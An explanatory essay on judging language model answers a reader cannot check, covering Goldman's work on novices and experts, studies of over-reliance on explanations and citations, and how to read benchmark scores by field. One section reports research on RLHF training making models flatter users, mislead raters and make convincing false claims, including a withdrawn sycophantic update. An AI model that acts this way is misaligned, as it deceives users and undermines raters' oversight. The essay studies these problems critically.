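# Trusting language model answers in fields you cannot check, and using published scores by field to decide how far

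## The problem of relying on an answer you cannot check

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. People ask these models about their illnesses, leases and tax returns, often because they do not know enough to work out the answers themselves. That lack of knowledge also makes it hard for them to judge the answers they get.

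A patient who takes lithium for bipolar disorder and has a sore back might ask a model whether ibuprofen or aspirin is the safer painkiller. The model correctly answers that aspirin is safer, because ibuprofen slows the rate at which the kidneys clear lithium and can raise its level in the blood until it becomes toxic, while aspirin has little effect on it. If the two drug names were swapped, the answer would be wrong, but it would describe the same mechanism in the same tone, with the same warning. A pharmacist would see the mistake at once, but the patient could not find it by rereading the answer, because nothing in the wording shows which drug actually slows the clearance of lithium.

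Careful reading catches some errors, such as a contradiction, a wrong sum, or an answer to the wrong question. But an answer can be free of these errors and still be false. A confident, orderly style doesn't show that an answer is true, because false answers can be written the same way.

### Trust, reliance and what a test measures

Trust here means believing that an answer is right, and reliance means acting on it. A patient may believe an answer about a tablet but still ring the pharmacist, or doubt it and take the tablet because the pharmacy is shut. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often answers of that kind are right. If 80 of every 100 such answers are right, a calibrated reader gives the next one about an 80% chance. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A calibrated reader can still do either. One who accepts every answer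 at 80% will accept a wrong one about a fifth of the time, but will know this in advance and can decide whether that risk is acceptable for the matter at hand.

The opinion column *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes trust between people as an expectation of competence, sincerity and care. It argues that tests can stand in for a machine's competence and its builders' honesty about the product for sincerity, but that a machine cannot care about anyone. People therefore trust machines in a narrower sense, within a known "safe operating range". A chip's specification, for example, gives the clock speed above which errors set in. Nobody has found such a range for language models. According to the column, it is more likely that extensive testing could give a model a rating for how often it makes things up.

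Such ratings come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Some benchmarks report results separately by field, such as law or health. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, with unanswered questions counted as not correct. Abstention means declining to answer or giving a response such as "I don't know."

### What a reader can check, and what only an expert can

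Some answers are easy to check. If the patient asks how many tablets to buy for thirty days at three a day, they can check the answer with a calculator. Someone who asks for a short program can run it to see whether it works on the inputs they try.

Other answers take some effort to check. A tenant whose model cites a statute can look it up and confirm that it contains the words quoted. The answer to the painkiller question can also be checked, since the leaflet packed with the lithium warns about anti-inflammatory drugs. Someone without a degree can make these checks, though they may take half an hour and require knowing where to look.

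Only an expert can judge some answers, such as whether a patient's last three kidney tests justify a change from lithium to another drug, or whether a court would apply a statute to a particular lease. Other readers can gather any number of documents and still be unable to weigh them. A single reply often combines such answers with claims that readers can check, and this can mislead them. A tenant might find the statute, see that the model quoted it accurately, and so trust the model's conclusion about the lease, which needed a lawyer to check.

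The benchmark GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, offers direct evidence that people cannot check some answers even with a search engine and some patience. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmarks, specialists with doctorates wrote and validated its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Steel.dev also says that skilled non-experts could not answer them reliably even with half an hour or more of unrestricted web access. LabIndex, another such site, reports that experts got 65% right in their own fields, while non-experts got 34%. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%.

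Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the two scores. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 34% implies a *k* of 12%, and a score of 65% implies 53%. The assumption is crude, because a search can rule out one option or lend false support to another, but it suggests that capable people could settle about one question in eight with a long session on the web.

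GPQA showed these people the right answer to every question alongside three wrong ones, and they mostly could not pick it out. They only had to assess answers they had been given, which is often easier than producing one. Their position was very close to that of the patient with the two versions of the painkiller answer.

GPQA was built by looking for questions with this property, so the result shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. It also shows that experts are imperfect checkers. Their accuracy was 65%, or 74% if mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards are discounted, according to LabIndex. Both human figures are for GPQA as a whole. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, prints them beside the 198 hardest questions, known as the Diamond set. Expert accuracy on that set is 81.3%, according to LabIndex.

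Models passed these human scores long ago. The best score that Artificial Analysis lists for the Diamond set is 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is now archived because Vals AI stopped running the test on new models once scores had bunched near the top. A layperson who asks a leading model a question like these will probably get a right answer but have no way to check it. An answer's reliability doesn't depend on whether the reader can check it, and relying on the model too little is as much a danger here as relying on it too much.

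### The novice and the expert

Philosophers worked on a version of this problem well before there were language models. The standard treatment is Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which traces the problem back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he is confident enough to use. He argues, against the philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's reliance on an expert need not be blind. The novice lacks the expert's reasons for a claim, but he may have reasons of a different kind for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Goldman considers five possible sources of these reasons, and each has some counterpart for a model.

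Goldman begins with the arguments the experts offer. Many of the premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of relying on quick, smooth replies, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give those without superior knowledge. For a language model, the counterpart to the experts' arguments is the explanation that comes with the answer. The worry about smooth replies is more serious here, because a model will produce an orderly reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not it has the better case. If the patient asks it to defend its answer, he gets more text that he cannot judge.

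Agreement among experts looks more promising, and here Goldman has a small piece of mathematics. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert asserts it, and Y the event that a second expert does. How far the two assertions together should raise one's belief in H depends on this ratio:

P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

Suppose the first expert would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the expert's assertion takes a novice from even odds to 80%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently multiplies the ratio by 4 again and brings the novice to about 94%. But if the second expert agrees with the first nine times in ten whether or not the claim is true, that agreement is no evidence for the claim, and the novice should stay at 80%. In Goldman's example of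 a guru with slavish followers, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own view.

A second source's agreement is evidence only if that source would have been more likely to disagree had the first been wrong. The obvious way to get a second opinion on a model's answer is to ask the same model again or to ask another company's model. If both models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. The Communications of the ACM column describes a similar problem with looking things up online, because what is on the web was already in the training data.

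Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement, because those who award a degree or licence certify that the candidate has mastered what they themselves regard as the fundamentals. A model can pass a licensing examination, but the examiners wrote it for human candidates. An appraisal of the model's work by practitioners is a closer counterpart to a credential. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, does something like this by grading models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote.

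Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. A model earns no fee for recommending a drug, but its developer has a commercial interest in satisfying users and in making the model look good. The second interest is a reason to prefer scores from an evaluator that does not sell the model. Goldman finds a bias that runs through a whole discipline harder to deal with, because an expert giving a second opinion has it too. Models that share training text could also share biases.

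The last kind of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. Goldman argues that novices can check some past answers even in a field they cannot judge, because a statement that only an expert can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can tell that the engine now starts. A novice can therefore establish, without becoming an expert, that someone who keeps getting such things right has knowledge the novice lacks.

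A patient could in principle keep this kind of record on a model, but it would take years, and many answers in medicine or law never lead to a result that shows whether they were right. A benchmark provides such a record to readers who don't know the field. Experts write the questions and decide the correct answers, and the evaluator gives the questions to the model and counts how many it gets right. The published score is the model's success rate on questions of that kind.

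A published score is only a second-hand track record, though. Goldman's novice sees the eclipse himself, but the reader of a score has to trust the answer key, and so relies again on the credentials of the people who wrote it. Answer keys also contain mistakes. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid.

The reader of a score has an advantage over Goldman's novice. Goldman remarks that a juror cannot go and collect the expert witnesses' past results, but models have all been given the same tests, and the results are public. The juror only has to decide which of two rivals is more credible, whereas the patient usually has one answer and has to decide how far to rely on it. For that, the patient needs an estimate of how reliable the answer is rather than a ranking. Arguments, a second opinion, credentials and conflicts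 of interest may all raise or lower the patient's confidence, but only a track record gives a frequency to start from.

### Is a model like a colleague?

People who use these models heavily and have thought about their errors still disagree about how far to trust them. Some treat a model much as they would a knowledgeable colleague, discounting what it says slightly but not checking everything. They argue that it is often enough to know that something is probably true, and that a reader who remembers that a certain share of answers will be wrong is handling evidence sensibly. They add that models tend to get the broad outline of a subject right, such as how bankruptcy works, even when they invent a detail. This reasoning works well for someone who wants an overview of a subject, but less well for the patient with the sore back, who needs a detail to be right.

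The best-known objection is about how models respond when they don't know something. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that people asked about crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain will generally say they don't know, if they have no reason to look informed. In TsviBT's experience, models do this much less often. When TsviBT tried them on reproductive biology, they routinely gave summaries that were false, misleading, out of date, or so vague that they satisfied without informing. The essay also points out that we trust people by subject, believing one friend about mathematics and another about photography.

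A model's failure to say "I don't know" can matter a great deal. Suppose a colleague is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and admits to not knowing the other 45. A model answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The model's accuracy is far higher, 80% against 50%, but the colleague's definite answers are right 91% of the time (50 out of 55), compared with 80% for the model's. Someone who has a single answer and cannot check it is therefore better off with one of the colleague's. The share of definite answers that are right is called reliability when answering, and people impressed by a model's range can easily overlook it.

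The objection is sound in principle, but whether it still applies depends on the model. TsviBT was writing in November 2025. A year later, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* by Artificial Analysis reports results from a test of factual knowledge across fields such as law, health and business, with no penalty for declining to answer. Of the questions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 4%, and it abstained or answered in part on the rest. Many human colleagues would do worse, especially those who have a reason to look informed. TsviBT allows for that exception, which covers many people who give advice for a living.

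## Why the way an answer reads is a poor guide

People who don't have a score to consult judge an answer mostly by its writing. A long, orderly, confident answer seems more likely to be right than a short or hesitant one. Several groups of researchers have tested this impression and found it a very poor guide to whether an answer is correct. So the first step in deciding how far to rely on an answer is to discount the impression it makes.

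### How well readers tell right answers from wrong

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects up to professional level, while the GPT-4o model had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few participants had the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided.

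The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, a probability they computed from its outputs and never showed to participants. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The comparison used two measures. Expected calibration error shows whether confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

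ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

If a reader gives 90% to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well the reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

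A reader can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If 80% of a model's answers are right, a reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has a calibration error of zero but no idea which answers are wrong. A published score can put a reader in this position.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' calibration error was much larger than the models', mainly because of overconfidence on the multiple-choice questions. Readers' confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' outputs therefore held a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but the prose conveyed very little of it.

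The size of the overconfidence should be interpreted with care. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would look overconfident on these questions. The AUC result is more worrying because the AUC does not depend on the share of right answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a reader sorts them into a convincing pile and an unconvincing one. With an AUC of 0.59, the reader might put 59% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones in the convincing pile. That pile would hold about 47 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 85% of it would be right. The unconvincing pile would hold 33 right and 12 wrong, so 73% of it would be right. An answer's chance of being right would therefore be only five points above 80% in one pile and seven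 points below in the other, which is far less than the difference the reader feels between them.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies were statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies.

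Expressions of doubt such as "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in the answers. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. A model's stated confidence can help in this way only if it goes down when the model is more likely to be wrong.

In the multiple-choice experiments, people who didn't know the field gained nothing by acting on their doubts about the model's answer. They chose the model's answer as their own final answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

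### What happens to "I don't know"

A person who cannot judge an answer can still decline to accept it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions together because the model almost always answered them wrong.

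In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without their asking, and they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who had no advice.

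Participants with access answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy and had no money at stake, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% without access to 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the one on the screen, because replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer would not have lowered that share. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

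Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. Under that rule, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is better than even. These participants consulted the model a little less often than those with no money at stake, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44, and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still declined only 2% of the questions. On these figures, they lost about 6 cents a question, while people without the model lost less than 3 cents.

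People with the model declined to answer 8% of questions when every question came with a reminder of the payments, and 2% when no money was at stake. People without the model declined 41% with the reminders and 32% with no money at stake. Incentives made people somewhat more careful, but having an answer in front of them had a much larger effect.

The advice in these experiments was wrong by design, so they show how access to an answer affects people's judgment, not how often models err. They show that an answer that is almost certainly false can more than double a reader's confidence. Some stronger models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions, though all of them failed on the sixth. If the advice had been mostly right, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would often have been the better choice. Nobody has yet tested whether people would give up "I don't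 know" as readily in that case.

### Explanations

Models usually explain their answers without being asked, and an explanation might help readers by giving them something to check. Two experiments compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only answers.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with replies attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had produced the replies with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and the search engine Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong, which participants did not know. Each reply came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

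Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, answered by DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the reasoning trace (the working text the model produces before it answers), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it.

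| Experiment | What readers saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
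| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

In the first row of the table, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer tended to be the one that sounded right.

In both experiments, an ordinary explanation raised people's acceptance of wrong answers by four or five points, which is overreliance caused by the explanation. But it raised their acceptance of right answers more, by 11 points in one experiment and 14 in the other. Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their description of one-sided explanations and reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation,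 at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with a one-sided argument, 41.9% with a trace, and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

People did best overall when they saw arguments on both sides, accepting fewer wrong answers and more right ones than with the answer alone. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. Even the best groups judged only 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An explanation seems to carry a little information, but readers get much less from it than they think.

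Whether an explanation feels helpful is an even worse guide. When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the accompanying answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time.

### Citations and a friendly manner

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one, or five. Some participants saw citations that linked to search results relevant to the answer, while others saw random links taken from other people's questions.

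Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to tell from chance. In a regression that allowed for age, education and other traits, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and a random citation reduced that gain by 0.27, so people still trusted an answer with an irrelevant link about 0.13 points more than one with no link. That effect is very small, and it disappeared when people inspected the random citations. Those answers averaged 7.55, which was not reliably different from answers with no citations. But people inspected citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and inspecting meant only hovering over the citation number to see the link's address.

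Links helped more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where adding them to a bare answer cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%. The two results are compatible because these links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one might find that it contradicted the answer. 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer for this reason. Citations help readers who check the sources, but the mere presence of a citation is not evidence that the answer is correct.

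A conversational style can also make false answers more believable. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, described in *Chat but Verify*, 477 people believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a false answer in a more or less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when it claimed that ginger was more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect, and because every answer was false, the experiment did not test how a friendly manner affects belief in true ones.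 But readers have no reason to trust an answer more because it is friendly, since a developer can make a chatbot chattier without making it more accurate.

### How training on approval can produce convincing errors

A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives us reason to expect that fewer of a model's errors will look wrong than if they were written at random. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This procedure checks whether an answer is true only in so far as the raters can tell, and a rater outside their own field is no better placed to tell than the patient with the two versions of the painkiller answer. When raters can't tell, a wrong answer that looks right gets as high a rating as a right one, and training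 reinforces whatever made it look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared to show directly that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models of the time this way, then gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten to check a computer program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Before the training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing.

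These figures have not held up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit, so the figures do not measure what ordinary training does. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising a model for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it.

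Training on feedback can make a model's answers more pleasing but less reliable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after such training. The share of its responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead also became more frequent in a test called Marketplace. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

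The pressure exists, but nobody has a sound estimate of how much more convincing it makes current models' errors. The practical consequence for a reader is modest. Because developers have worked directly on the polish of answers, polish is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be in the work of a person who had to know the subject to write well about it.

### What the text does give away

The most useful sign of a wrong answer in the text itself is a contradiction. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations they had generated for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. Even a reader who knows no geography could notice the contradiction in one reply, which put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share about half.

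A contradiction in the explanation is a good reason to stop relying on an answer. None of the explanations for the 12 right answers contained one, but 12 is too few to show that this never happens. Even if a fifth of all explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, a sample of 12 could have none by chance. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not.

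Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence than finding one. Taking the counts at face value, a consistent explanation accompanies every right answer and three quarters of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. A reader who thought the answer had an 80% chance of being right would move to 84%. The researchers had also told the model, which dates from 2024, to defend a given answer, and its explanations were short enough to compare line by line. In a long reply on a technical subject, a reader may not know enough to see that two statements conflict.

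An explanation that a reader finds unhelpful is also a sign that the answer may be wrong, but a weaker one. Palod and colleagues report a test in which half of all answers were wrong. Their figures imply that about 56% of the answers with an unhelpful reasoning trace were wrong, against 45% of those with a helpful one. This difference justifies a second look at an answer with an unhelpful explanation, but an answer with a helpful one is still nearly as likely to be wrong as the average answer.

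## Finding a score for the field and checking what it measures

A published score gives a reader a starting point that doesn't depend on how the answer is written. To use a score, the reader names the field and the kind of task, looks for a test whose sample questions resemble their own, notes who ran it and under what conditions, and checks whether it measures what its label describes. This last step takes the most work, because a test labeled "medicine" or "reasoning" can have serious faults that the label doesn't reveal.

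### From a question to a test

The name of a field is too broad to be the only guide to choosing a test. A tenant who asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit and a solicitor who wants a merger agreement drafted both need legal help. But the tenant needs one rule applied to a few facts, and the solicitor needs a long document with hundreds of correct details. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other. The tenant should look for a test of short questions about legal rules, and the patient who takes lithium should look for one built from health questions.

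Sample questions are a better guide to a test than its name. Readers who can't answer them can still see whether they resemble the questions they would ask themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that most popular benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions, so samples are usually easy to find. It also lists the subjects that the best-known tests cover. GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A gardener who used its score as a measure of biology would be relying on about 20 of its 198 questions, perhaps none of them about plants.

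Scores also depend on how the test was run. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks, warns that choices such as the wording of the prompt can change the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare. Anthropic's launch comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 contains several examples. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, against 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But Fable ran at the Xhigh effort setting and Carbon at Medium, so the figures don't show which model is better at equal effort. Either model will give different results at another setting, and more effort doesn't always help, since Fable scored lower at Max, the top setting, than at Xhigh.

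The reader also needs a score for the exact version they use. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mythos has the top score for protein design in Anthropic's comparison, but most people cannot use it. Newer versions do not always score higher. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% on a health test called HealthBench Professional, while its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 56.6%, according to results listed by Vellum, a software company.

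It can be harder to spot which tools the model used and which tasks the score excludes. A score earned with a search engine applies only to readers whose model can also search. The published results for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, leave out nine tasks that triggered a fallback to another model. If a user's question triggers the fallback, the answer comes from a model that the score doesn't measure.

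### What the laboratories report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish scores in release reports, which announce a model and compare it with its rivals, and in system cards, which describe its safety testing at greater length. Coding and science get the most space. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has sections on coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering, but none on medicine or law. Its comparison contains 15 score lines, and the ones Franzen describes are for coding, business automation, knowledge work, cybersecurity and protein design.

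OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra covers more of the professions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists results for professional work, scientific research, the interpretation of biological data, and legal assignments. But for these fields it gives the gaps between models instead of their scores. On the legal test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate, which could mean 11% against 5% or 85% against 40%. A law firm can use that result to choose between the two models, but a tenant can't learn from it how often the model is right.

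Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon only to a limited group by 9 November 2026, and Anthropic's comparison has no score for it on several lines. Franzen also reports that the model scored 59 points on the Intelligence Index, but this overall measure from Artificial Analysis can't replace a score in law or health.

The main source for health is OpenAI's HealthBench, which is included in the health chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Vellum reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, after an adjustment for the length of its replies. The score measures how well replies met physicians' criteria, not the share of replies that were correct. A reply can lose points for leaving out useful advice even if everything in it is true, and it can earn most of its points despite containing a dangerous mistake. A patient can take 63.4% as a sign that the replies fall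 well short of what physicians wanted, but not as a 63.4% chance that an answer about lithium is correct.

The same system card tests for made-up facts on cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful to a developer, but users can flag only the mistakes they notice, and a reader outside their field is worried about the mistakes they would miss. The biology and chemistry sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assess whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous if misused, so a high score there doesn't measure how well it answers a patient's questions.

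GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, compares a model's work with that of human experts on professional tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 70.9% of the time. The score shows how the model compares with experts, not how often its answers are correct, so a model that equalled a mediocre expert on every task would score 100%. The result is also a year old and describes a model that OpenAI has replaced several times.

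### What independent evaluators add

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers some of the same fields and comes from Artificial Analysis, which does not sell a model. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks, and second to Fable 5.2 in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. The factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, comes closest to what a reader with a short question needs because it separates wrong answers from questions the model declines to answer.

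Other published figures mix fields. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites a score of 59.3% on a test of professional work that includes some law. The test covers 55 areas, and the model could be far better or worse at law than at the other work. If law made up five of the areas and each area counted equally, the model could have scored zero on law and still reached 59.3% by averaging about 65% on the rest.

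The table lists published results that a reader might find in late 2026 for questions in particular fields.

| Field | Test | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 63.4% of points, GPT-6 Astra | Vellum |
| Life sciences | LifeSciBench | 60.3%, GPT-6 Astra | Vellum |
| Life sciences | GeneBench Pro | 37.8%, GPT-6 Astra | Vellum |
| Medicinal chemistry | MedChemBench (OpenAI's internal test) | 49.3%, GPT-6 Astra | Vellum |
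| Chemistry, physics, biology | GPQA Diamond | 96.3%, GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98%, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Law | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra at more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate | Newsroom America |
| Business automation | Test in Anthropic's comparison | 53.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon | Franzen |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1%, Fable 5.2 | Franzen |
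| Mixed professional work | Test of 55 areas | 59.3%, GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Lawyer |

The percentages can't be compared from row to row. The scores of 98% in mathematics and 37.8% on GeneBench Pro reflect the difficulty of each test as well as the model's ability, so the lower score doesn't mean the model will get most everyday genetics questions wrong.

Some kinds of work have no published score. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched public benchmarks to the activities that make up jobs. The benchmarks covered processing information and solving problems most heavily, and covered no physical or managerial activities. A manager who asks a model how to settle a dispute between two employees will therefore find no published score for that task.

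### What the laboratories leave out

A developer can make its model look better than it is, using only accurate results, by choosing which ones to report. Suppose two models are equally good and each wins ten of twenty tests by luck. If one developer publishes only the ten tests its model won, the table shows ten wins out of ten. Claude models lead on 14 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison, but Anthropic chose the tests, so the count is weak evidence of how the models would do on other tests.

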